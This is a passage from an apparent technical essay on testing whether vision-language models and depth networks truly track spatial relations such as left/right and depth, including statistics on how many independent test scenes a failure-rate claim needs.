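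| Tracks depth under these conditions | Answers that follow depth when named cues point elsewhere | Errors that follow a cue, or the same answers with the wrong picture |
| Represents and uses depth | Evidence of tracking, a readout that needs the picture, and edits that change the answers as predicted | Edits that work equally well without the picture, or random edits that do as much |
| Was selected to track depth | Training data in which depth and the cues came apart | Cameras or labels that never separated them |

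The order is only approximate. A model that estimates every distance at half its true value tracks depth but doesn't agree with real distances, so an engineer who needs distances in metres has to test both tracking and agreement.

### Left, above and in front in Qwen2.5-VL-7B

This small open model from 2025 gave answers about left and right on ViewSpatial that depended on the picture, but it is less clear that they depended on the layout of the room. Suppose a chair is 1 m to the right of the camera's axis and 2 m deep, while a lamp is 1.5 m to the right and 6 m deep. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the chair appears 500 pixels right of centre and the lamp 250, so the lamp is farther right in the room but appears to the left of the chair in the picture. A test would need many such pairs to show whether the model judges positions in the room.

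The evidence best supports the claim that Qwen2.5-VL-7B tracks left and right in the picture. Kang and colleagues' edits only moderately support the stronger claim that small open VLMs represent and use left and right.

The wrong-photograph test refutes the claim that the model tracks above and below on ViewSpatial. An edit that worked without the picture can't support the stronger claim that the model uses this relation. This conclusion doesn't extend to What'sUp, where the model's answers about objects on or under a table did depend on the picture.

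The model's answers about front and back depended on the picture on both benchmarks, but matched the answer key only on What'sUp. It is less certain that the model tracks depth, because the experiment with reversed row codes suggests that height in the frame contributes to its answers. The evidence for front and back therefore shows only agreement on particular benchmarks.

### Structure and scale in depth networks

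For most of the networks that Jiang and colleagues tested, the results support a claim of agreement about structure in scenes like those in the benchmarks, provided the reference depths are sound. A claim of tracking would need pictures in which the cues for structure conflict, and the benchmarks weren't designed to provide them.

The failures on scale were too common to support a general claim of agreement. The paired photographs of tables with and without objects don't establish tracking either, because the networks may have responded to clutter instead of using the objects' sizes.

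These experiments didn't edit the networks' internal states, so they can't show which states the networks use to set the scale. Training history is stronger evidence of grounding for networks that learned from laser readings and many different cameras than for a VLM that learned from pseudo-labels.

### How many scenes a claim needs

If a model fails in a fraction p of scenes, the chance that it passes n independent scenes in a row is:

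chance of no failures = (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that fails on 1% of scenes has just under a 5% chance of passing 299 independent scenes without a failure. Passing about 300 such scenes without a failure therefore supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that a model's failure rate is below 1%. With no failures, the number of scenes needed is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate. The same claim requires about 475 scenes if the model fails once and about 630 if it fails twice. The engineer has to fix the number of scenes and the definition of failure in advance, because adding scenes until the result looks good weakens the guarantee.

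The rule also means that a short test can prove only a little. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 each got all 16 statements right when Dan put objects on pedestals to make height in the frame misleading. Even if the statements were independent, this result would be compatible with an error rate of up to 17%.

Many pictures of one scene don't count as many scenes. If a network misjudges the scale of a room, it will probably do so in most pictures of that room. When each scene has m pictures and the correlation between their results is r, a common approximation is:

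effective number of pictures = total pictures / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

HAMMER has 775 test photographs from seven scenes, or about 111 per scene. If results within a scene have a correlation of r = 0.5, the photographs provide only about as much information as 14 independent ones. If all the photographs of a scene passed or failed together, there would be only seven independent results. Even seven passes would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 35%.

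Each condition in the claim also needs its own scenes. If the warehouse wants a rate below 1% in daylight, at night and in dust separately, it needs about 900 scenes.

Safety standards for self-driving cars leave much of the choice of criteria to the developer. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system, such as a car's perception, performs inadequately even though nothing has broken. It requires developers to set and justify their own acceptance criteria, and doesn't fix a maximum depth error or a number of test scenes. UL 4600, which covers autonomous vehicles and other autonomous products, requires a documented argument that the product is safe but doesn't set a single pass mark for perception. A developer who accepts at most one failure in 10,000 scenes would need about 30,000 independent scenes without a failure to support a claim that the system meets that limit.
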